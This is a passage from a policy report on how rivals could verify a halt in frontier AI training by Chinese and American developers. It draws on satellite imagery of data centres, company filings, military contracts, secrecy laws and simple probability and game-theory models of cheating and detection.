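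6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion = 3.2 × 10^24 operations

If the model was trained on a single pass through the data, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about nine and a half days to train it. The training would use a third of the computation at which the EU requires a developer to give notice.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3, released in August, has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of larger-scale training after pretraining. The completion rate on the company's own coding test rose by more than half. A halt that covered only pretraining would not have prevented this improvement.

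Zhipu also tested GLM-5.3-Flash on two public platforms under the name Ox-Alpha before announcing it. For a while, competitors could use the model without knowing who had made it.

If a Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, a rival would lose much of its evidence about that developer's work but should not assume that secret state work had begun. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max model private in September 2025 and sold access to it, as American companies do. If several competing developers closed their models within a few weeks, that would suggest a government order, because their commercial interests differ. Even then, the purpose might be safety or denying the models to foreign competitors, rather than secret state work.

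### What Zhipu told its investors

Zhipu and a competitor, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus put its research and development costs at $227.5 million for the first half of 2025, up from $122.5 million a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its revenue was only $27.2 million. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) attributes the company's loss mainly to development costs, especially computing power.

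The prospectus also gave outsiders a rough picture of Zhipu's investors and customers. Zhipu had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight funding rounds. Webull, a share-trading platform, mentions state-owned capital among the investors, and The Gentle Light, a news digest, names Alibaba, Tencent and regional government funds. uSMART, a Hong Kong broker, reports that Zhipu's models had served over 8,000 institutions.

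Zhipu said it would spend about 70 per cent of the proceeds on developing general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028. If it halted that work, it would have to tell shareholders that it was using the money for something else. Its regular results would be less useful as evidence of a halt. Zhipu reported R&D spending of 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) for the first half of 2026, but that figure, like Anthropic's, would cover both training that a halt forbids and research that it allows.

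The state can limit what Chinese companies disclose when they list abroad or in Hong Kong. Since March 2023, they have needed official approval before giving documents containing state secrets to their bankers, auditors or foreign regulators. A company could therefore leave a contract with a secret program out of its prospectus without breaking Chinese law.

Companies also have their own reasons to say little about hardware. A developer that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers, for example, would be unlikely to disclose it. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) reviewed developers' disclosures about the training hardware for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. Among notable developers, it could identify only Zhipu as having used Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhipu discloses more about inference in its interim results,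 where it says it uses over 100,000 Chinese chips for that purpose.

Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts too, but they also run huge shopping, gaming and payment businesses. Their capital spending is the most useful figure, but it can mislead. Tencent's fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2025, and its managers blamed the supply of AI chips. If Tencent had declared a halt that summer, the fall would have seemed to confirm it.

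DeepSeek has no listed shares, so outsiders learn about its hardware from job adverts and leaks. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the company advertised for a data-centre engineer in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, which analysts took as a hint that it was building there. Bloomberg then reported plans for a site of about one gigawatt. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the first order at 160,000 or more Huawei chips, for inference rather than training. DeepSeek had not confirmed the project when The Next Web reported on it in *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The most detailed account of DeepSeek's computing comes from a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which Tech Buzz China tests against public evidence in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's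 AI Hardware Claims*.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a data centre that Huawei is building in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It estimated the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100e, which is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Date | Evidence | Estimated capacity (H100e) |
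|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 is complete and some of its cooling fans are turning | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 has turning fans and cars parked outside | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 has turning fans | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 | Forecast for Building 2, three months after a local government notice of its completion | 104,000 |
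| 17 February 2028 | Forecast for Building 6, from how long similar buildings took | 141,000 |

Analysts can tell that a fan is turning because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so the moving blades leave coloured streaks. In March 2026 they also saw water vapour above Building 1 but not above Building 4, and concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. By then, Building 4's structure had been complete for more than a year, apart from some cooling towers. A shortage of chips or equipment could explain the delay.

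The analysts estimated the site's power in their usual way, then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has 76 per cent of an H100's performance, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e. The four most advanced buildings had an estimated capacity of 286 MW, between those of the backup generators (230 MW) and the substation (304 MW).

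Epoch AI assessed Huawei's Horinger data center using a local government notice, company disclosures and a reported figure that about 76 per cent of the server space in the whole district was occupied, although Xataka and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* both write that it had no official data. The working buildings would have about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full, and about 53,000 if half were empty. Satellite images can't show how full the racks are, and the Chinese authorities could change occupancy figures or stop their publication.

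Official statistics are hard to interpret. The Horinger authorities count 62 data-centre projects and 146,000 petaflops of AI computing, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. Chips do about twice as many operations if each is half as precise, but the article doesn't give the precision. At 8 bits, which is Epoch AI's measure, the district would have about 74,000 H100 equivalents, less than Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's campus alone. At 16 bits it would have about 148,000. The authorities probably use the 16-bit measure; otherwise, either their figure or Epoch AI's is wrong.

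The users of other sites are less certain. The data-centre company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, at 123,000 H100e, is bigger than Huawei's, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as the possible owner and user of the chips. The buildings are not secret, and CNN's reporters saw company names on the façades there and interviewed local people, while guards scanned construction workers' faces, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*.

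Local governments also publish investment approvals and invitations to bid for computing centres. In July 2025 Bloomberg found plans in such documents to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts, but it could not establish how the operators would get them. After that publicity, operators would have good reason to omit chip names from future tenders.

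### Military purchases and data-centre owners

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish notices of some of the contracts they award. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The notices name 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which won at least two contracts.

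Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. But state firms and defence-linked research institutes took 11 of the top 15 places, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the other companies have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Civilian universities won contracts too. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fourteen in the two years, for work such as tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

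The notices contain no sign of a frontier training project. The 2,090 that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, and Zhipu alone spent more than half that total on R&D in six months. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA's published requests for bids cover a wide range of military uses of AI, including decision support and sensor data. A secret effort to train a frontier model would be unlikely to appear in either set of documents. McFaul and colleagues exclude classified contracts and note that winning a public tender can lead to invitation-only work. Outsiders may therefore lose sight of a supplier as its work becomes more sensitive.

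A developer's models can also reach the military without the developer appearing in a notice. 100 Trust, a private firm, has reportedly won some of the largest contracts to integrate DeepSeek's models into the PLA's systems. The weights are public, so 100 Trust would not have needed DeepSeek's help.

For *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese AI data centres from public sources, about half of them operating, and traced 856 owners, operators, technology suppliers and parent organisations. They found military, defence or sanctions-related ties for 88 of these organisations, or about 10 per cent. Strider sells intelligence to companies and governments, and SCSP is an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness in AI.

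The "ties" in that count range from being a registered supplier to the PLA to merely selling to a firm under American sanctions. A stronger example is the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which advertises "smart military" services, including drone development. But that evidence comes from the center's own marketing, and a center with secret military customers could leave them out.

### How the state can close the view

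China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Chinese officials deny that this obliges companies to spy. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argues that the law matters less than foreigners think, because the state could obtain a company's cooperation without it. If he is right, repealing the law would do little to reassure a rival, and a company's promise not to help the state would be hard to rely on.

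The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the organisation's activities. Such an organisation may do little in an ordinary year, but it gives officials a way to pass on instructions that outside investors would not see.

In 2023 China limited foreign access to several databases that researchers had relied on, including CNKI, its main collection of academic papers and theses, and company registers that show ownership. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that American think-tank studies, including some by CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions. McFaul and colleagues still collected later notices, so the restrictions were incomplete. But their work and Strider's depend on public Chinese records, and each such study gives officials another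 reason to restrict access.

Travel limits restrict another source of information, the people who work on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. The authorities may have feared arrests abroad as well as leaks. Either way, fewer staff can take jobs overseas, talk at conferences or defect, so rivals have fewer chances to learn from them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, defected during a trip to France. If the limits also cover an employee's family, the employee has more to lose by staying abroad.

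One government holds all these controls, so several traces could fail together. Suppose five traces each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a covert project within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 83 per cent, and a year without exposure raises a rival's confidence that there is no project from 80 to 96 per cent. If there is an even chance that the state has secretly closed all five, the detection probability halves and confidence rises only to 87 per cent. This second calculation assumes that the rival would not notice the closures. Everyone would notice if Zhipu failed to publish its results, because the Hong Kong exchange would suspend its shares.

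### Ordinary firms or instruments of the state

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that private technology firms account for most of the growth in Chinese AI, though state funds and subsidised computing have helped them. It says the government wants AI mainly for economic uses such as manufacturing and health care, but also for the armed forces. Some of the state's support has been wasteful, including its allocation of chips to companies.

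Much of what the companies do fits this reading. Zhipu and MiniMax raised prices in 2026 because demand exceeded their computing capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Electricity at about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and a cold climate attract data-centre operators to Horinger. One operator told the news agency EFE that it installs only 10 per cent more than customers have ordered, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). It has reason to be careful, because Tencent estimates that Chinese computing centres use their AI chips less than 30 per cent of the time on average. So much idle capacity looks more like speculative building than a carefully run state project, though a covert project could also use it.

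Strider and SCSP, by contrast, argue that China's data centre construction is a state campaign rather than a market trend. Global Times, a state newspaper, also presents private data centres as the fulfilment of a national plan, but it has an obvious interest in giving the plan credit. American officials have made more serious accusations. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. In November the Financial Times described a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA against American targets, which Alibaba denied. Neither accusation came with enough public evidence for outsiders to check them.

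I think the commercial reading better explains how these companies behave day to day. But it is weak evidence of what they would do under orders, because a firm that wants profits and has no safe way to refuse the government would probably comply. A rival trying to verify a halt has to plan for that possibility, whatever it thinks of the founders' motives.

### If DeepSeek or Alibaba stopped

A real halt by DeepSeek would remove a capable team from the open race, but it might also be a sign of a secret state program, because the government could have moved the researchers into one. If a rival is 80 per cent confident that China has no secret program, and thinks a DeepSeek halt is one and a half times as likely with such a program as without one, the halt should lower its confidence to 73 per cent. If the rival instead thinks Beijing would stop DeepSeek mainly as part of a genuine national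 halt, and so considers the halt one and a half times as likely without a secret program, its confidence should rise to 86 per cent.

What happens to the people and chips after a halt would be more informative than the announcement of it. Epoch AI's forecast for Building 6 at Horinger implies that each Huawei chip DeepSeek plans to buy has about half the computing power of an H100. An order of 160,000 would therefore provide just under 80,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as the whole Horinger campus has now. If a state program took over the site after a halt, satellite images would still show the same buildings and turning fans.

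Alibaba's case is harder because it rents computing to others. It could stop training its own models and still keep every data centre busy with customers. A state program could be one of those customers under another name, perhaps without Alibaba's engineers knowing. Alibaba would record the payments as cloud revenue.

A rival could check more if Beijing imposed a halt on every company. Large data-centre projects now need central approval before construction begins, and operators have to meet set levels of use, according to Inc. Russia's account of BloombergNEF's research. The government could stop approving projects, and satellites could confirm that building had stopped. The government probably also has figures on how heavily operators use their chips, which it could share if it wanted others to believe that the halt was real. Neither step would rule out a program at a site that never went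 through the civilian approval system.

### How American companies look from Beijing

Chinese analysts can read Anthropic's prospectus and count the cooling fans at the Abilene data center, so they start with far more information than their American counterparts. They also have reasons to doubt that American companies are independent of their government. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the United States compel American communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, under orders the companies must keep secret. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described this kind of access to data held by Google and Microsoft, both now major AI companies.

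Some features of Chinese firms that worry Americans have rough American equivalents. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in 2025. Several AI companies sell to the American military. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 came in an unpublished letter. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its products. Beijing could easily see that as a company acting for its government.

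Chinese regulators take the suspicion seriously, or at least find it useful. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them. Nvidia said they did not. RAND notes that policy debate in Washington sometimes treats AI as a race to build a system with general human-level abilities. An official in Beijing who took that talk literally would expect the American government to keep at least one program running during any halt.

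American companies can resist their government more openly than Chinese companies can. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone and fought the order in court. No large Chinese company has done this in a comparable case. The FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. A Chinese analyst could reply that the world knows about Apple's refusal only because the government made its demand in open court.

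## When AI companies move into defence contracts and government sites

American AI companies also work for their government by choice. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. By May 2026 the Pentagon had announced deals to run eight companies' technology on its classified networks, but it did not publish the prices or terms.

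A company can go further by building models for classified use, getting security clearances for its staff or using a data centre on a military base. Eventually the government could run the whole project itself. Each step hides some traces of the work from outsiders but leaves others visible.

| Step | Example by December 2026 | What outsiders lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified contract | The four agreements of July 2025 | Descriptions of some of the work | The company's name, the date and the price ceiling |
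| Model on a classified network | Claude from June 2024; eight companies' deals in May 2026 | Prices, terms and amount of use | The company's name and officials' remarks |
| Version built for secret use | Anthropic's ClaudeGov | Launch dates and test scores | The public model it probably came from |
| Cleared staff | OpenAI engineers working inside the military | What those people are doing | Job adverts and career histories |
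| Data centre on federal or military land | Sites offered by the Energy Department and the Air Force | Some local planning records | The building, its power supply and its chip orders |
| Government-run project | None known | Accounts, customers and releases | Power, chips and people who change jobs |

### Contracts and classified networks

A rival can use the price ceilings on the 2025 agreements to work out the most that the contracts could pay for. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year, enough to rent about 5,700 H100s year-round at an illustrative $2 an hour each. A training run well beyond the frontier might need hundreds of thousands. According to its notice of OpenAI's award, the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the start, so the actual payments could have been far below the ceiling. The contract alone could not have paid for a run that large, though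 a company could still use its own chips for the Pentagon.

The terms took much longer to come out. The Intercept published them fourteen months after the companies signed, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their frontier models performed and how they expected the technology to develop. The American government would therefore probably learn of a halt, or a violation of one, well before Beijing did. Later amendments added new work, but the government blacked out the descriptions of it.

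Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, in June 2024. OpenAI signed a deal to do the same on 27 February 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of them were still finalising the details, so the announcement does not reliably show when any company's work began.

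Many legislators knew little more than the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter of 6 July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. If such a company declared a halt and then released nothing, a rival would have no earlier pattern of releases for comparison.

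Officials do disclose some information about the networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said which models military users liked and which was fastest. Another official complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, though the War Department had said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them there. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal added models from two more companies at the end of August.

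The complaint suggests that in September 2026 at least some government users had less useful AI tools than commercial customers did. This is weak evidence against a secret frontier model, because an official using the general portal probably would not know about one.

### Models and staff for secret work

Companies usually build the government version of a model from one they already have. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said they refused less often when handling classified material. Outsiders therefore knew these models existed but could not test them.

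OpenAI's plans became known by accident. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the refusal wording. A government lawyer first told the reporters that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The contract for classified networks, signed on 27 February, has the same Mission Models heading, but the government redacted everything under it.

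A rival can infer from that heading that OpenAI agreed to some work on special models, but not how much computing the work needs. Adapting a finished model usually takes far less computing than pretraining a new one, so a company could truthfully say that it had stopped all large training runs while still refining a model for the Pentagon. If the company had also promised to stop reinforcement learning, the same work might break that promise.

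The February contract also lets OpenAI place its engineers inside the military, including at combat commands. Engineers with clearances can go to prison for discussing work that colleagues elsewhere in the company could describe to a journalist. Inside a special access program, they might not tell even their managers. Public career profiles or job adverts that ask for clearances could still show a rival that they had moved.

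A developer may not know how the government uses its model. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that the American military had used Anthropic's models to identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If a government used a model to do AI research on its own chips, the model's developer might not know, and the research could continue even if the developer had sincerely promised to halt.

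### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government stop its contractors from using Claude. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon had notified Anthropic of the decision by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

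There were two designations, under different laws. A California court struck down one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings before.

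The lawsuits put facts about classified work on the public record. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov once it was in use. The court still thought Anthropic had influence over the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. A foreign analyst could learn from this roughly how control passes from the developer to the government.

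By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic to other companies and expected to finish that month, according to Michael. If Anthropic and OpenAI both declared a halt now, a rival would have less reason to suspect hidden military work at Anthropic. It is hard to believe that Anthropic and the Pentagon staged their quarrel to mislead Beijing, since Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

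But the break was only with the Pentagon. On 27 October Anthropic agreed to sell Claude to civilian agencies at a 40 per cent discount, including for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The former officials who support Anthropic in court say the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. A rival would have to consider that Anthropic might return to classified work, perhaps without announcing it.

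### Federal land and the Genesis Mission

The government has also offered companies land to build on. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It hoped the first data centre would be running by the end of 2027. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee.

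Private companies would build and pay for the data centres on federal land, so leases, loans and chip orders would still leave traces. Local zoning rules largely don't apply on federal land, so there may be no planning files or council hearings. The data centres would normally still need air-pollution permits, though a president can exempt a federal facility when national interests require it.

Outsiders lose more visibility when a government computer runs a company's model on a classified network. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network later that year. Outsiders know where the computer is and who made the model, but not what the scientists use it for.

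The Genesis Mission could greatly expand such work. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's stated purpose is to speed up science. The platform must follow the government's rules on classified information. That December, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

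Some of the hardware is large enough to interest a rival. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip performs like a B200, Solstice would provide about 250,000 H100e, which is far more than El Capitan, a quarter of the capacity at Abilene, and half of what the Plan A scenario assumes for a secret project. The US government could secretly train a frontier model on Solstice for months and describe the work as materials science, though there is no public evidence that it plans to.

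### What the law lets companies leave out

Members of Congress can read the classified annexes that set out secret spending, but only in a secure room, and they can't discuss them in public. Shareholders of a company paid from this spending may not learn about the contract, because SEC rules keep classified information out of company filings. The rules call for a statement from the relevant agency instead, from which a careful reader could infer that the company has left something out.

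Listed companies normally have to keep accurate records and proper financial controls. Under Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, the head of a national security agency, acting under the president's authority, can release a company from those duties by a written order about a specific matter. The order expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency sends a summary of its orders to the congressional intelligence committees every October. No public list shows which companies have received these orders.

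For example, a company with such an order could record a secret training contract as ordinary cloud revenue. The exemption covers record-keeping and controls, but the section doesn't mention fraud, so it doesn't clearly permit the company to lie to investors about a halt. OpenAI has little need for the exemption while it is private.

A rival might learn nothing about secret AI work from a company's sales figures, even if they are honest. Governments provide about a fifth of SpaceX's sales, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), and many of its launches already carry secret satellites. An extra $100 million a year for secret AI work would add about 0.5 per cent to its sales of $18.7 billion, which include xAI's.

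State AI laws make exceptions too. Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could affect the confidential summaries that developers send to the state. New York's RAISE Act also permits redactions.

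Outside auditors may provide another check. Companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor without the right clearances could examine a company's public models but not its classified ones.

### The case for a national project

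The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wants the government to go much further. In November 2024 it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they need.

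Harris and Harris (2025) argue for putting such a project behind government security in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and AI researchers. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If China can steal each advance, they argue, the United States has no real lead to lose. Good security also takes years to build, so they want work on a protected gigawatt-scale data centre to begin before the danger is obvious.

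Their proposal covers the data centre itself, staff vetting, and protection against spying through the signals that computers give off. They also want the project to help disrupt similar efforts in rival countries. The published copy is partly redacted, and they randomised the length of the blacked-out passages so that readers could not guess the missing words.

Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't check how complete the penetration is. If the claims are right, Chinese spies inside OpenAI would currently be among Beijing's best sources on whether OpenAI had complied with a halt. Suppose Beijing was 80 per cent confident that OpenAI had stopped, and its spies had a 60 per cent chance of discovering continued work within a year. A year without such a report should raise Beijing's confidence to 90.9 per cent. If the new security cut the spies' chance to 10 per cent,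 Beijing's confidence would rise only to 81.6 per cent.

This is a serious drawback, but not a decisive one. The same spies can steal models, and the United States might reasonably care more about preventing theft than about reassuring China. Reassurance would matter more if Washington wanted a mutual halt, because China would be unlikely to stop based on promises from a government that had just hidden its AI program and was trying to sabotage China's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argue that rivals would act against such a project if it sought lasting dominance.

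A single project could also have advantages in a negotiation. The government could commit it to a halt directly, instead of persuading several competing companies, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes building in ways to stop it. A board with legal authority would approve each new training run, staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and a separate team would develop ways to verify international agreements.

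These features would make a real halt easier to order, but they would make it easier to prove only if the government let foreigners see the results. The team developing methods to prove a halt would also work inside the project that most needed checking. If negotiators wanted to use those methods, it would help to design the data centre for inspection from the start, since equipment built to keep out all outsiders might be hard to adapt later.

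### A halt that leaves a classified contract in place

Chinese analysts already follow the American deals. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Pentagon press releases, says frontier models, cloud computing and military data are coming together on classified networks in a lasting system that the armed forces can keep upgrading. An analyst who holds that view would probably not assume that a halt at OpenAI covered the company's military work.

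A defence contract gives a company that falsely claims to have stopped training frontier models a better place to hide that training. But if OpenAI announced that it had stopped and kept its Pentagon contract, this would be almost no evidence of cheating, because an honest company could keep running its existing models for the military. Losing the contract would also be little evidence that training had stopped, since Anthropic lost its classified work without halting anything.

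In a hypothetical case, 1,000 developers declare a halt and 800 of them stop. Of the 200 that cheat, 140 do so in their ordinary operations, where a rival has a 90 per cent chance of catching them within a year. The other 60 cheat under classified contracts, where the chance is 30 per cent. After a year, the rival has caught 126 of the 140 and 18 of the 60, leaving 56 undetected. It can then be 93.5 per cent confident (800/856) that any developer it hasn't caught has stopped.

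| Where the cheating would happen | Confidence after one clean year | After two |
|---|---|---|
| All in ordinary operations | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 30% in classified work | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| All in classified work | 85.1% | 89.1% |

In the middle case, classified work accounts for less than a third of the cheating but three-quarters of the cheating still hidden after a year. More satellite images of commercial data centres would hardly help detect cheating in classified work.

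If a developer had access to government computers, giving up rented capacity would also be weaker evidence that it had stopped training, because it could move the work to a machine like Solstice. Its accounts would show research spending falling in either case.

The rival could ask whether the halt covered classified work. A clear yes would help a little, because executives would be taking a legal risk if they lied to investors. But the company might not be free to answer, and if the government told every contractor to refuse the question, a refusal would not be evidence either way. Officials could answer for the company, but they may want something in return. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, raised the issue of exchange when giving advice about talks with China in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's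 Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She urged negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for their own.

A halt by every American company at once would be the hardest to interpret. It could be the national halt that Beijing had hoped for, or the work could have moved to a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a project could use the Defense Production Act to take up so much computing power that private frontier training became impossible, though lawyers dispute how far those powers go. The companies' accounts, releases and job adverts would then correctly show that they had stopped, while the government project used their chips and best researchers.

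## Restraint between a transparent rival and an opaque one

Suppose an American AI company and a Chinese state program both promise to stop the same work. Using the illustrative figures from earlier examples, a rival would have a 0.9 probability of catching the company within a year if the company continued the work, and a 0.3 probability of catching the state program if the program did. Each side has to decide whether to keep its own promise and whether to go on trusting the other's.

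### When cheating pays

Let p be the detection probability, G the gain from cheating that stays hidden, and L the loss if a rival finds out. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL

which is the same as saying that p is below G / (G + L). If G and L are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The company, watched at 0.9, would therefore keep its promise, and the state, watched at 0.3, would break it. The company would cheat only if it stood to gain more than nine times what it could lose. The state would cheat even if its gain were only half its possible loss.

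The comparison slightly overstates how well detection deters the company, because a finding deters only if it comes before the project has achieved its aim. At the same yearly rates, a rival would catch a six-month project at the company with probability 0.68 and a three-month project with probability 0.44. The three-month probability is below the threshold, so a short enough covert project could tempt even a closely watched company.

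False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer faces a probability f of wrongful punishment, it expects to lose fL, and the threshold rises to (G + fL) / (G + L). With G equal to L and one honest developer in ten wrongly punished, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55. As f approaches p, deterrence disappears, because a government gains little from forgoing a weapon if it is about as likely to be punished either way.

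### When the other side should stay

Now take the side that is deciding whether to trust. Mutual restraint is worth R to it, being cheated costs it S, and leaving the deal is worth 0. If it believes with probability q that the other side has stopped, staying is worth qR − (1 − q)S. It should stay only if

q > S / (R + S)

With R = 1 and S = 9, it needs 90 per cent confidence. As calculated at the start, a year without findings raises its confidence in a rival from 80 per cent to 97.6 per cent for the company and 85.1 per cent for the state. This is enough to sustain restraint towards the company but not the state.

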